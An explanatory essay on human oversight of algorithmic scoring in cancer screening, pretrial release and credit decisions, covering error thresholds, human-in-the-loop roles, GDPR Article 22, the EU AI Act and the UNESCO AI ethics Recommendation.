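# Human oversight of AI in healthcare, court and credit decisions, and why responsibility stays with people

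## How algorithms enter decisions about patients, defendants and borrowers

Hospitals, courts and lenders use algorithms to help decide who needs treatment, who waits for trial in jail and who gets a loan. Most of these algorithms take a record about a person and estimate the likelihood of a hidden condition or future event, such as a tumour, a missed court date or an unpaid debt. Laws and ethical codes commonly require human oversight, meaning that a person checks the estimate or can overrule it. How much that requirement achieves depends on when in the process the estimate arrives and what happens next.

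### Three cases, from data to consequence

Germany runs a breast screening programme for women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If they still suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests and sometimes a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to work with an AI system. The system tagged scans as "normal" if it rated them highly unsuspicious. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the system rated highly suspicious, its "safety net" displayed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had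 to reconsider the scan and either accept or reject the suggestion.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. Those acceptances led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Every scan also had a second reader, who might have found some of these cancers without the alert. Radiologists also questioned some of the AI's "normal" tags, sending 8,032 scans with that tag to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

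After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which now supports the tool, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that hundreds of thousands of assessments are done each year. The PSA uses nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each factor carries a fixed number of points. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence.

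Local officials then write a table that matches scores to conditions of release. In an example from Fresno County, California, a defendant who scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest falls under release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return to court. A defendant who scores 5 and 6 falls under supervision by pretrial services.

The judge has more information than the scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and years in the area. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which describes the same court, points out that this choice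 does not fully determine who goes home.

Credit scoring relies on records of earlier loans. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the classic method in a text that dates from 2007. The modeller collects a sample of old accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, along with about 750 rejected applications. Statistical analysis identifies the traits that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as past repayment, current debt and time with the same employer, and each trait earns points. The bank adds up a new applicant's points and gives credit if the total reaches its cut-off. Some banks also set a band of scores within which a member of staff reviews the application and uses judgment.

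Lenders have since taken automation much further. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* quotes the chief executive of OppFi, a US lender, who reported a fourth-quarter auto-approval rate of 79% and said it let the company approve more customers "without human interaction".

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A score is a number that ranks people by the estimated likelihood of some event. It need not be a probability. The FDIC notes that most credit scores only rank borrowers, and that the bank has to work out separately what default rate each score corresponds to. A threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes, and using one can lead to two kinds of error. A false positive is a person above the risk threshold for whom the event never happens, such as a healthy woman whose scan is flagged, a defendant who would have come to court,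 or an applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a person below the threshold for whom the event does happen.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 117,709 past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The model gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Radiologists had found cancer at 737 of these screenings, and another 200 cancers were found later, mostly within two years of a clear result. Readers can calculate how each threshold would have performed by itself from the published distribution of scores for the model's newer version.

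| Scores flagged | Examinations flagged | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 12,605 | 778 | 159 | 11,827 |
| 9 and 10 | 24,151 | 833 | 104 | 23,318 |
| 8 to 10 | 37,226 | 860 | 77 | 36,366 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 catches 55 more cancers and adds 11,491 false alarms, or about 209 for each extra cancer. The next step down adds about 483 false alarms for each extra cancer. Medical papers describe this trade-off in terms of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared). *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes most thresholds as attempts to balance the two. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 raises sensitivity from 83% to 89% and reduces specificity from 90% to 80%.

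The data don't determine which row's threshold is right, because that depends on how people value the two errors and what they do with a flag. A programme that flags scores of 9 treats one missed cancer as at least as bad as 209 false alarms. That may be quite reasonable if a false alarm requires a minute's extra attention from a radiologist. It is much harder to defend if every flag leads to the further imaging, repeated surveillance and low-yield biopsies that *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* lists as the consequences of false positives.

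Somebody has to choose the threshold, usually long before any particular case comes up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI's developer chose it for two English screening centres, using 10,000 cases from each to suit the local recall rate. A bank's management weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. For the PSA, judges, prosecutors and public defenders decide locally. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) notes that their choices reflect policy goals, statutes and the services available, so identical scores can bring different advice in different counties. There is no agreed method for making the choice. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, call it "presently unclear" how to set a threshold below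 which no radiologist would need to read a scan.

The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can discover them. A missed cancer tends to surface eventually. But a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, and a defendant in jail has no chance to show up for court voluntarily. Lending to rejected applicants just to find out would cost too much, so lenders assume how they would have behaved, which the FDIC calls reject inferencing. The mistakes that later embarrass courts and banks are therefore mostly false negatives. This probably pushes thresholds towards caution, which harms people who would have done nothing wrong.

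### Information, recommendation or decision

An algorithm's output can be information, a recommendation or a decision. It is information when it adds to what a person knows without pointing to an action, a recommendation when it names an action that the person may refuse, and a decision when it takes effect without anyone acting on it. APPR says the PSA does not recommend release or detention, so a score of 4 on its own is information. The local table turns the 4 into a recommendation, which a Dane County judge may accept, modify or ignore. A credit score becomes a decision when the lender applies a cut-off with no band of scores set aside for human review.

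The software's role depends on how people use its output, and the same output can serve different roles. In Germany, the "normal" tag informed radiologists, who still read the scan. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which nobody reads the tagged scans, where the same tag would be a decision. Some arrangements fall between these roles. In a Swedish trial that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read scans with high scores. The score determined how many radiologists read each woman's scan, but not the diagnosis. A recommendation that the reviewer always accepts is in effect a decision, which is why automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can undermine oversight.

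The systems described so far produce predictive scores. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead produce text, such as a summary of a patient's history or a draft ruling. This text has no threshold to adjust and no simple count of false positives. Its errors include omitted facts and invented precedents. A language model can also supply the reasons for a decision along with the conclusion.

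The European Commission discusses a case of this kind in its guidance on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A system for repetitive court cases extracts the facts of a claim, searches for similar past decisions and drafts passages for the judge's final text. The Commission classes the whole system as "high-risk" because its combined outputs "may materially influence the outcome", although extracting and sorting facts would by itself count as preparatory work and could fall outside that class. The Commission's view seems right, because a judge who starts from a finished draft has in effect received a recommendation.

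Evidence about AI that scores cases does not automatically apply to AI that works with text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes systems that flag findings in images from systems that help with open-ended reasoning, where a clinician must build a diagnosis and plan from unstructured information. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, which are both flagging tasks.

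### The people involved and what they stand to lose

Four parties recur in all three fields. Article 3 of the AI Act defines two of them, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Article 3 does not define the other two, who are the reviewer, who checks or acts on the output in a single case, and the affected person, whose case it is. In the German study, the provider was the company Vara, the deployers were the screening sites, and the reviewers were radiologists. For the PSA, the provider is Arnold Ventures, the deployer is the local court system, and the reviewer is the judge. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, and many of its applicants have no reviewer.

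This division of labour means that some parties know more about the models than others. The FDIC reports that vendors sometimes refuse to share key formulas or code with the banks that buy their models, though it still holds bank management ultimately responsible for checking that the models work. Vendors also change their products. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of the Norwegian model, 58 of the 737 cancers found at screening rose to the top score under the newer version and 11 fell below it. A clinic that flagged only women with the top score would have flagged different women after the update without changing its own policy.

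A decision is high-stakes when it is hard to reverse or affects a person's rights or livelihood. Cancer screening and bail clearly qualify, because a patient cannot get back the months in which a tumour grew, nor a defendant the weeks spent in a cell. Annex III of the AI Act also lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, alongside tools that help judges apply the law and systems for emergency patient triage. Credit is a less obvious case because a refused applicant can try another lender and a private firm does not ordinarily owe anyone a loan.

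The reason, given in Recital 58 of the Act, is that credit scores determine access to money and to essentials such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. People with low scores who do get credit also pay more for it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) calculated that cardholders with the lowest scores who carried a balance on general-purpose cards paid interest and fees of 36% a year on what they owed, against 13% for those with the highest scores. Part of that gap compensates lenders for a real difference in risk, but people whose scores are wrongly low also pay more.

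The US Congress treated private lending as a public concern in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974), which spoke of lenders' "responsibility to make credit available with fairness, impartiality". Congress argued that ending discrimination by sex or marital status would strengthen competition and help stabilise the economy. The law now also covers race, religion and national origin, among other grounds, though lenders may still refuse credit for other reasons. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025) applies the protection to "any aspect of a credit transaction", including loans to small businesses.

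If a bank's model scores an applicant just below the cut-off and the refusal goes out automatically, arguably no one decided the case, since no employee looked at it. The bank is still answerable for the refusal because it chose the model and set the cut-off, and it can owe the applicant an explanation. At a bail hearing, the judge makes the decision, but the officials who matched scores to conditions and the organisation that built the score may also be answerable for it. A rule that a person must make each decision is therefore different from a rule that a person must answer for it, and either can hold without the other.

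## What counts as a human in the loop

A rule that a person must make each decision means little until someone specifies what that person has to do. The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the steps from an algorithm's output to its effect on someone's life. A human is in the loop if the output cannot take effect until that person acts. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop (some writers say "off" it) if nobody has either role.

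The Dane County judge is in the loop because the judge must rule before anyone is released, whatever the score. If a lender's software approves loans while an analyst watches the results and can halt approvals, the analyst is on the loop. If the analyst leaves and nobody takes over, humans are out of the loop.

These labels depend on how one describes the task. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of an elevator, which has had no human in the loop since operators disappeared if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but has every passenger in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a bank where nobody takes part in "deciding this application" can still claim to have humans in the loop, because several managers take part in "running the lending policy". They also point out that people select the training data and frame the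 question that the system answers, so no machine ever decides alone. Lawmakers still tend to focus on whoever is closest to the individual case, because that person is easy to identify.

A person can also be in the loop without being useful. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people who merely rubber-stamp an output, since laws regularly put people in that position. Under European law, only "meaningful" involvement counts. A clerk who just clicks "approve" is therefore in the loop by their definition, but a regulator may still consider the decisions solely automated.

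### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop, and say that the list is not exhaustive.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes transfusions, because the patient refuses blood |
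| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot starts a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the outcome | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person as a person and not as a data record | A judge hears a defendant before ruling |
| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor keeps the final say over software that suggests treatments |
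| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about automation | An official signs a form because the procedure has a box for it |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | To keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in a self-driving truck |
| Interface | To help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into software |

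One person can fill several of these roles, but they require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies results needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there to absorb the blame needs neither. A bank employee who can explain a refusal but not reverse it may justify decisions well and still be useless to an applicant whose file contains another person's debts. A radiologist who never meets patients may catch many of an algorithm's errors but do little to protect patients' dignity.

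Some roles conflict. A person who provides friction helps by being slow, whereas a person who provides resilience may have only seconds to react. Keeping doctors in the loop to protect their jobs is bad for patients if the doctors introduce more errors than they remove. Crootof and colleagues observe that professions often present job protection as error correction. A legislature that accepts this argument may overlook the option of requiring better algorithms. Some loss of accuracy can also be justified. Crootof and colleagues think the value of having a judge hear a case and explain the sentence might be reason enough to keep one, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

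Human reviewers whose role is to correct errors can still leave many in place, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. According to an audit that Crootof and colleagues cite, 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so human review may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, a process in which nearly half the fraud findings are false has not corrected its errors adequately.

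Crootof and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a person to justify a decision may therefore make it look more legitimate, even if the reasons that person gives have nothing to do with how the system reached its result. Laws rarely specify which role the person should play, and Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 oversight policies found that the policies often assume abilities that reviewers lack.

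### GDPR Article 22: decisions without meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision counts as solely automated if no human played a meaningful part in it. The article therefore covers the automatic refusal of an online loan, but not a radiologist's diagnosis, even if software prompted it, provided that the radiologist really considered the scan.

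The law firm Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* explains that EU regulators read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, not merely a right to object. An organisation may still automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

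Article 22 does not define "solely". The regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted the word in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, welcomed their position that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the oversight must be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review should cover all the relevant data, including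 anything the affected person has added.

Those conditions apply at two stages under the equivalent UK law, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils. Human review before a decision can take it outside the rules on automated decisions, while human review after an automated decision is one of the safeguards within those rules. The UK privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, regards the conditions for meaningful review as similar at both stages, but notes that intervention after an automated decision is necessary only case by case. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 of them ask for a person, it needs 20 reviews to meet the safeguard, but 1,000 to avoid automated decision-making.

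Article 22 also has a weakness because it focuses on the last step, according to Crootof and colleagues. An algorithm may sort or score people early on and leave the official little real choice, even though a human still makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap for credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, described the proposal as a move away from the general ban. The member states' governments resisted. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text, from early 2026, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. That text was a negotiating draft, but if the final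 version follows it, the ban will stay as it is.

### The United Kingdom relaxes the ban

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 of its version with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the legal scholar Huq (2026) dates the new safeguards to 5 February 2026.

Article 22A puts the regulators' idea into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Article 22C allows most other automated decisions, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain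 human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

Huq notes that the Article 22C safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. A borrower refused by software can demand that a person review the decision, but one refused by an employee who followed the software's advice has no such right under Article 22C if the employee's involvement was meaningful.

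In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough and criticised how little the law does to ensure more than that. Crick (2026), a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, sets out the committee's reason in the commentary *Human rights in the loop*. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

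Independence is a harder requirement to meet than authority. An employee may have the right to reject a recommendation but never form a separate opinion because they saw the recommendation first. One remedy is for reviewers to commit to a view before they see the output. The German screening programme's "safety net" works this way, because the alert appears only after a radiologist has cleared the scan. The programme's "normal" tag does not offer the same protection if the radiologist sees it before reading the scan.

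The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot risks. It therefore recommended duties along the whole supply chain. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), these would include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and an obligation to disclose and explain the use of AI that significantly affects people. These recommendations are not law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

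### The AI Act: designing for oversight and staffing it

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Act divides the work of oversight between a system's provider and its deployer.

Article 14 deals mainly with the provider's part. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

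- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital, court or bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

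Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. A bank could let a model decide applications alone and still comply with Article 14 if a capable person monitored the model and could override or stop it. The main exception is systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For most high-risk systems, then, a human on the loop satisfies the Act. The bank would also have to comply with GDPR Article 22.

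Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act for mixing purposes. They thought its oversight duty was meant partly to correct errors and partly to protect dignity, but the draft relied on methods from product safety law. Those methods are better suited to fixing a scanner that misses tumours than to helping a defendant who wants a judge to listen, because a better interface can't resolve the defendant's complaint.

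These duties do not yet apply. Most were due in August 2026, but legislators split the AI Act amendments from the GDPR proposals so that they could move the deadline in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Council confirmed a compromise on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and gave the listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and tools for judges, until 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, a group that included medical devices in the original Act, has until 2 August 2028.

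Organisations could use that time to work out what adequate oversight looks like, but they have little guidance. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 14. The Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk settles who needs an overseer, but not how much time or training the overseer should have. McClune (2026), in the November opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, still complained that "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it."

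### When an official signs a recommendation

The tests so far concern the reviewer or the system's design. English public law also places a duty on the authority that relies on the system, even when a person has clearly made the decision.

The duty comes from a dispute about schools. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones. That left little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. In the resulting case, reported in 1977, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had addressed the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established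 whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. The House of Lords ruled against him.

Huq applies this duty to an official who signs an AI recommendation, arguing that if AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as the facts of the individual case. How much inquiry is enough depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. A council that uses software to put letters in date order would need to know very little about it, but one that refuses support because of a risk score would need to know at least whether anyone had tested the score on people like the applicant. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that an authority unable to explain the quality of its key inputs may struggle to defend its decision.

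Courts enforce the duty only lightly. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, the court held that the choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

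Huq's reading fits the reasoning in *Tameside*, since an official who relies on a score without knowing whether it works resembles a minister who never found out whether the council could cope. Craig's worry is still reasonable, though, because an authority that had read one respectable validation study would probably survive a legal challenge, even if a better study would have led it to decide differently. The duty binds only public bodies, so it can apply to a state hospital but not to a private lender.

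### Three hard cases

A reviewer who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. No law sets a minimum time, and 72 seconds may be plenty for a file with one disputed fact. But if each file contains bank statements and a letter from the applicant, it is hard to see how the reviewer could thoroughly assess all the relevant data in that time. Most files may also get less than the average. A conscientious reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 60 most doubtful files has about 32 seconds left for each of the other 340. Since the test applies to each decision, the 60 might involve meaningful review while many of the rest were solely automated.

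An auditor can test a reviewer by planting files with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The auditor would learn more this way than by counting overrides. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) proposes that reviewers should depart from the system's output often enough to prove that they can. But if the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override only 8 of the 400 files, and a careless one might override 8 that the system got right.

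Suppose the reviewer may override any output but must write a justification each time, while agreeing takes one click. The reviewer has full authority on paper, but a five-minute justification uses up the time for about four other files, so the procedure discourages only disagreement. Requiring reasons is still useful, because it deters arbitrary overrides and gives the affected person something to contest. An employer could correct the imbalance by also requiring short reasons for a random sample of acceptances and allowing time for both. Otherwise, the arrangement probably passes a test of formal authority but fails the committee's test of independence.

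Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that a specialist team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. The judgment matters because the court expected evidence of what the review team could do and had done, not just that it existed, and held the lack of that evidence against Uber.

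Regulators have since taken up a separate complaint, which a French human rights group brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French data protection authority, CNIL, announced in August 2026 that its Dutch counterpart had fined Uber €824,990,000. According to Hennis, Uber's software had suspended accounts over suspected fraud and permanently closed some over low ratings, and the regulator found that the company had broken both the ban on fully automated decisions and the duty to tell drivers about them. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions.

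Uber had built the software it used, so it had no supplier to blame. Hennis argues that a supplier would not have helped, because Article 22 places the duty on the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the tool. A bank that buys a scoring model can get accuracy tests and technical documents from the vendor, but these cannot show that anyone at the bank looked at an applicant's file before refusing the loan.

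## How the UNESCO Recommendation assigns responsibility

The European and British rules apply only within their own borders, whereas UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has almost every country as a member. Those countries adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021, and it was published in 2022. Under the Recommendation, a person or an organisation must always be answerable for the use of an AI system, and a person must also have the final word on some kinds of decision. The text is inconsistent about which kinds.

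### From expert draft to adopted text

UNESCO's member states commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. The following March, the agency's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, who wrote a first version in about six weeks. A public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts then revised their version into the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which UNESCO sent to governments in September.

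Forty-eight member states sent comments, and 102 then took part in the negotiation in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) says that the April session covered only a very small part of the text, so officials spent another 12 days between sessions working through more than 300 amendments.

Russia proposed a late amendment saying that states should apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought this was already implied, but they accepted the words. A state therefore breaks no international obligation merely by ignoring the Recommendation, and a patient or borrower cannot sue anyone under it. States keep any existing duties under human rights treaties, because the final provisions rule out any reading that would reduce them.

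### How the passages on human oversight changed

Most paragraphs have the same number in the experts' draft of September 2020 and the text adopted in November 2021, so the changes are easy to see.

| Paragraph in the adopted text | Draft of 2020 | Text of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | A human makes the final determination in life-and-death cases | The same, and also where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse |
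| 35 | It "must always be possible" to attribute responsibility | States "should ensure" that it is always possible, including when someone seeks a remedy |
| 36 | People sometimes "have to" rely on AI | People sometimes "choose to" rely on AI, but as a rule should not cede life-and-death decisions to it |
| 38 | People have a "right to be aware" of decisions based on algorithms | People should be fully informed, even if an algorithm only informed the decision, and should be able to ask a member of staff to correct it |
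| 42 | Responsibility always ends with "AI actors" | The same, in line with each actor's role |
| 68 | States should introduce or clarify liability rules | States should do so "where necessary" |
| 123(e) | Humans take final decisions on diagnosis and treatment | Humans "always" take them |

Between the draft and the adopted text, the wording became less binding but the content mostly grew, as paragraph 38 shows. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, the negotiators removed the word "right" from the passage on being told about algorithms because some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the adopted paragraph adds that a person whose rights or freedoms are affected should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and put their case to a designated employee "able to review and correct the decision".

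The protection in paragraph 38 is wider than the one in the UK's Article 22C because it applies whether the software made the decision or only advised the person who did. But unlike Article 22C, paragraph 38 is not enforceable.

The change from "have to" to "choose to" in paragraph 36 is small but useful. A hospital short of radiologists could say it had to rely on software, as though nobody had made a decision. Under the adopted wording, relying on the software is a choice that someone can ask the hospital to defend. Paragraph 26 changed in the same direction. The experts wanted AI users to justify their choice of method, and under the adopted text users should also justify using AI at all.

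The adopted text also replaces the experts' word "behaviour" with "functioning" in three places that describe algorithms or AI systems. The rapporteur gives no reason for the change, but it fits a document that treats AI as something people use and are responsible for, and that recommends that governments raise public awareness of how language can make machines seem human.

### "Human" responsibility can rest on a company

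Paragraph 36 contains the Recommendation's best-known principle, that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The responsible party need not be an individual, such as a doctor or a judge. Paragraph 35 allows responsibility to be assigned to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", and paragraph 68 refers to "natural or legal persons". A legal person is an organisation that can own property, owe debts and appear in court, such as a company or a university. A bank that refuses loans automatically can therefore meet the Recommendation's requirement for human responsibility by being the responsible party itself.

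Holding a company legally responsible is sensible, because a bank can pay compensation and change its cut-off score, while a junior employee can do neither. Holding it ethically responsible, which paragraph 35 allows in the same sentence, is less obviously right, because philosophers disagree about whether a company can be to blame in addition to the people who run it.

The word "existing" matters too, because without it a state could create a new kind of legal entity for an AI system and name that entity as the responsible party. Paragraph 68 addresses the same possibility by advising states not to give AI systems legal personality. UNESCO's rapporteur records a strong consensus for this advice. The only recorded reservation came from Japan, whose delegates thought it important not to end the discussion, since there was no international agreement on the question and it might become relevant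 later.

The Recommendation does not address an easier way to avoid paying, which is to sell the software through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The subsidiary is an existing legal entity, so responsibility can be attributed to it, but a patient who won a case against it might collect very little. Paragraph 68 recommends liability rules but does not recommend that states ensure the liable party can pay. A state that took the principle seriously would also need a measure such as compulsory insurance.

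When several parties contributed to a decision, paragraph 42 places responsibility on "AI actors". Each actor's responsibility should correspond to its role. The Recommendation defines AI actors as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from research through maintenance to final shutdown. Examples include programmers, companies and end-users.

Suppose a provider updates its breast-screening software, a clinic keeps its old threshold, and a radiologist clears a scan that the earlier version would have flagged. The patient turns out to have cancer. All three are AI actors. The provider answers for the update, the clinic for keeping the old threshold without checking it, and the radiologist for the reading. Paragraph 42 gives no method for dividing blame among them, so a court would have to do that under national law.

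The court would also need evidence, which paragraph 43 is meant to secure. It calls for audits, impact assessments, protection for whistle-blowers, and systems whose workings an auditor can trace. If the clinic kept no record of which version of the system scored each scan, nobody could show whether the update made a difference. Responsibility would still be attributable in principle, but the patient would have trouble showing who was responsible.

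### When a person must decide

By themselves, the paragraphs on responsibility would allow a bank, a court or a hospital to automate every decision as long as someone answered for the results, but other paragraphs limit this.

Paragraph 26 requires "final human determination" where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. Detention before trial clearly qualifies, and a refused credit card probably does not. A refused mortgage is less clear, because the applicant can apply again but someone else may have bought the house by then.

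The Recommendation does not define "determination" or specify how much time, information or training the person making it needs. A judge who spends ten seconds on each case and always follows the score would comply with its wording, but European regulators would not accept this as meaningful review. The Recommendation comes closest to addressing this problem in paragraph 51, which was not matched by any similar request in the 2020 draft and calls on governments, companies and civil society to study how AI recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions.

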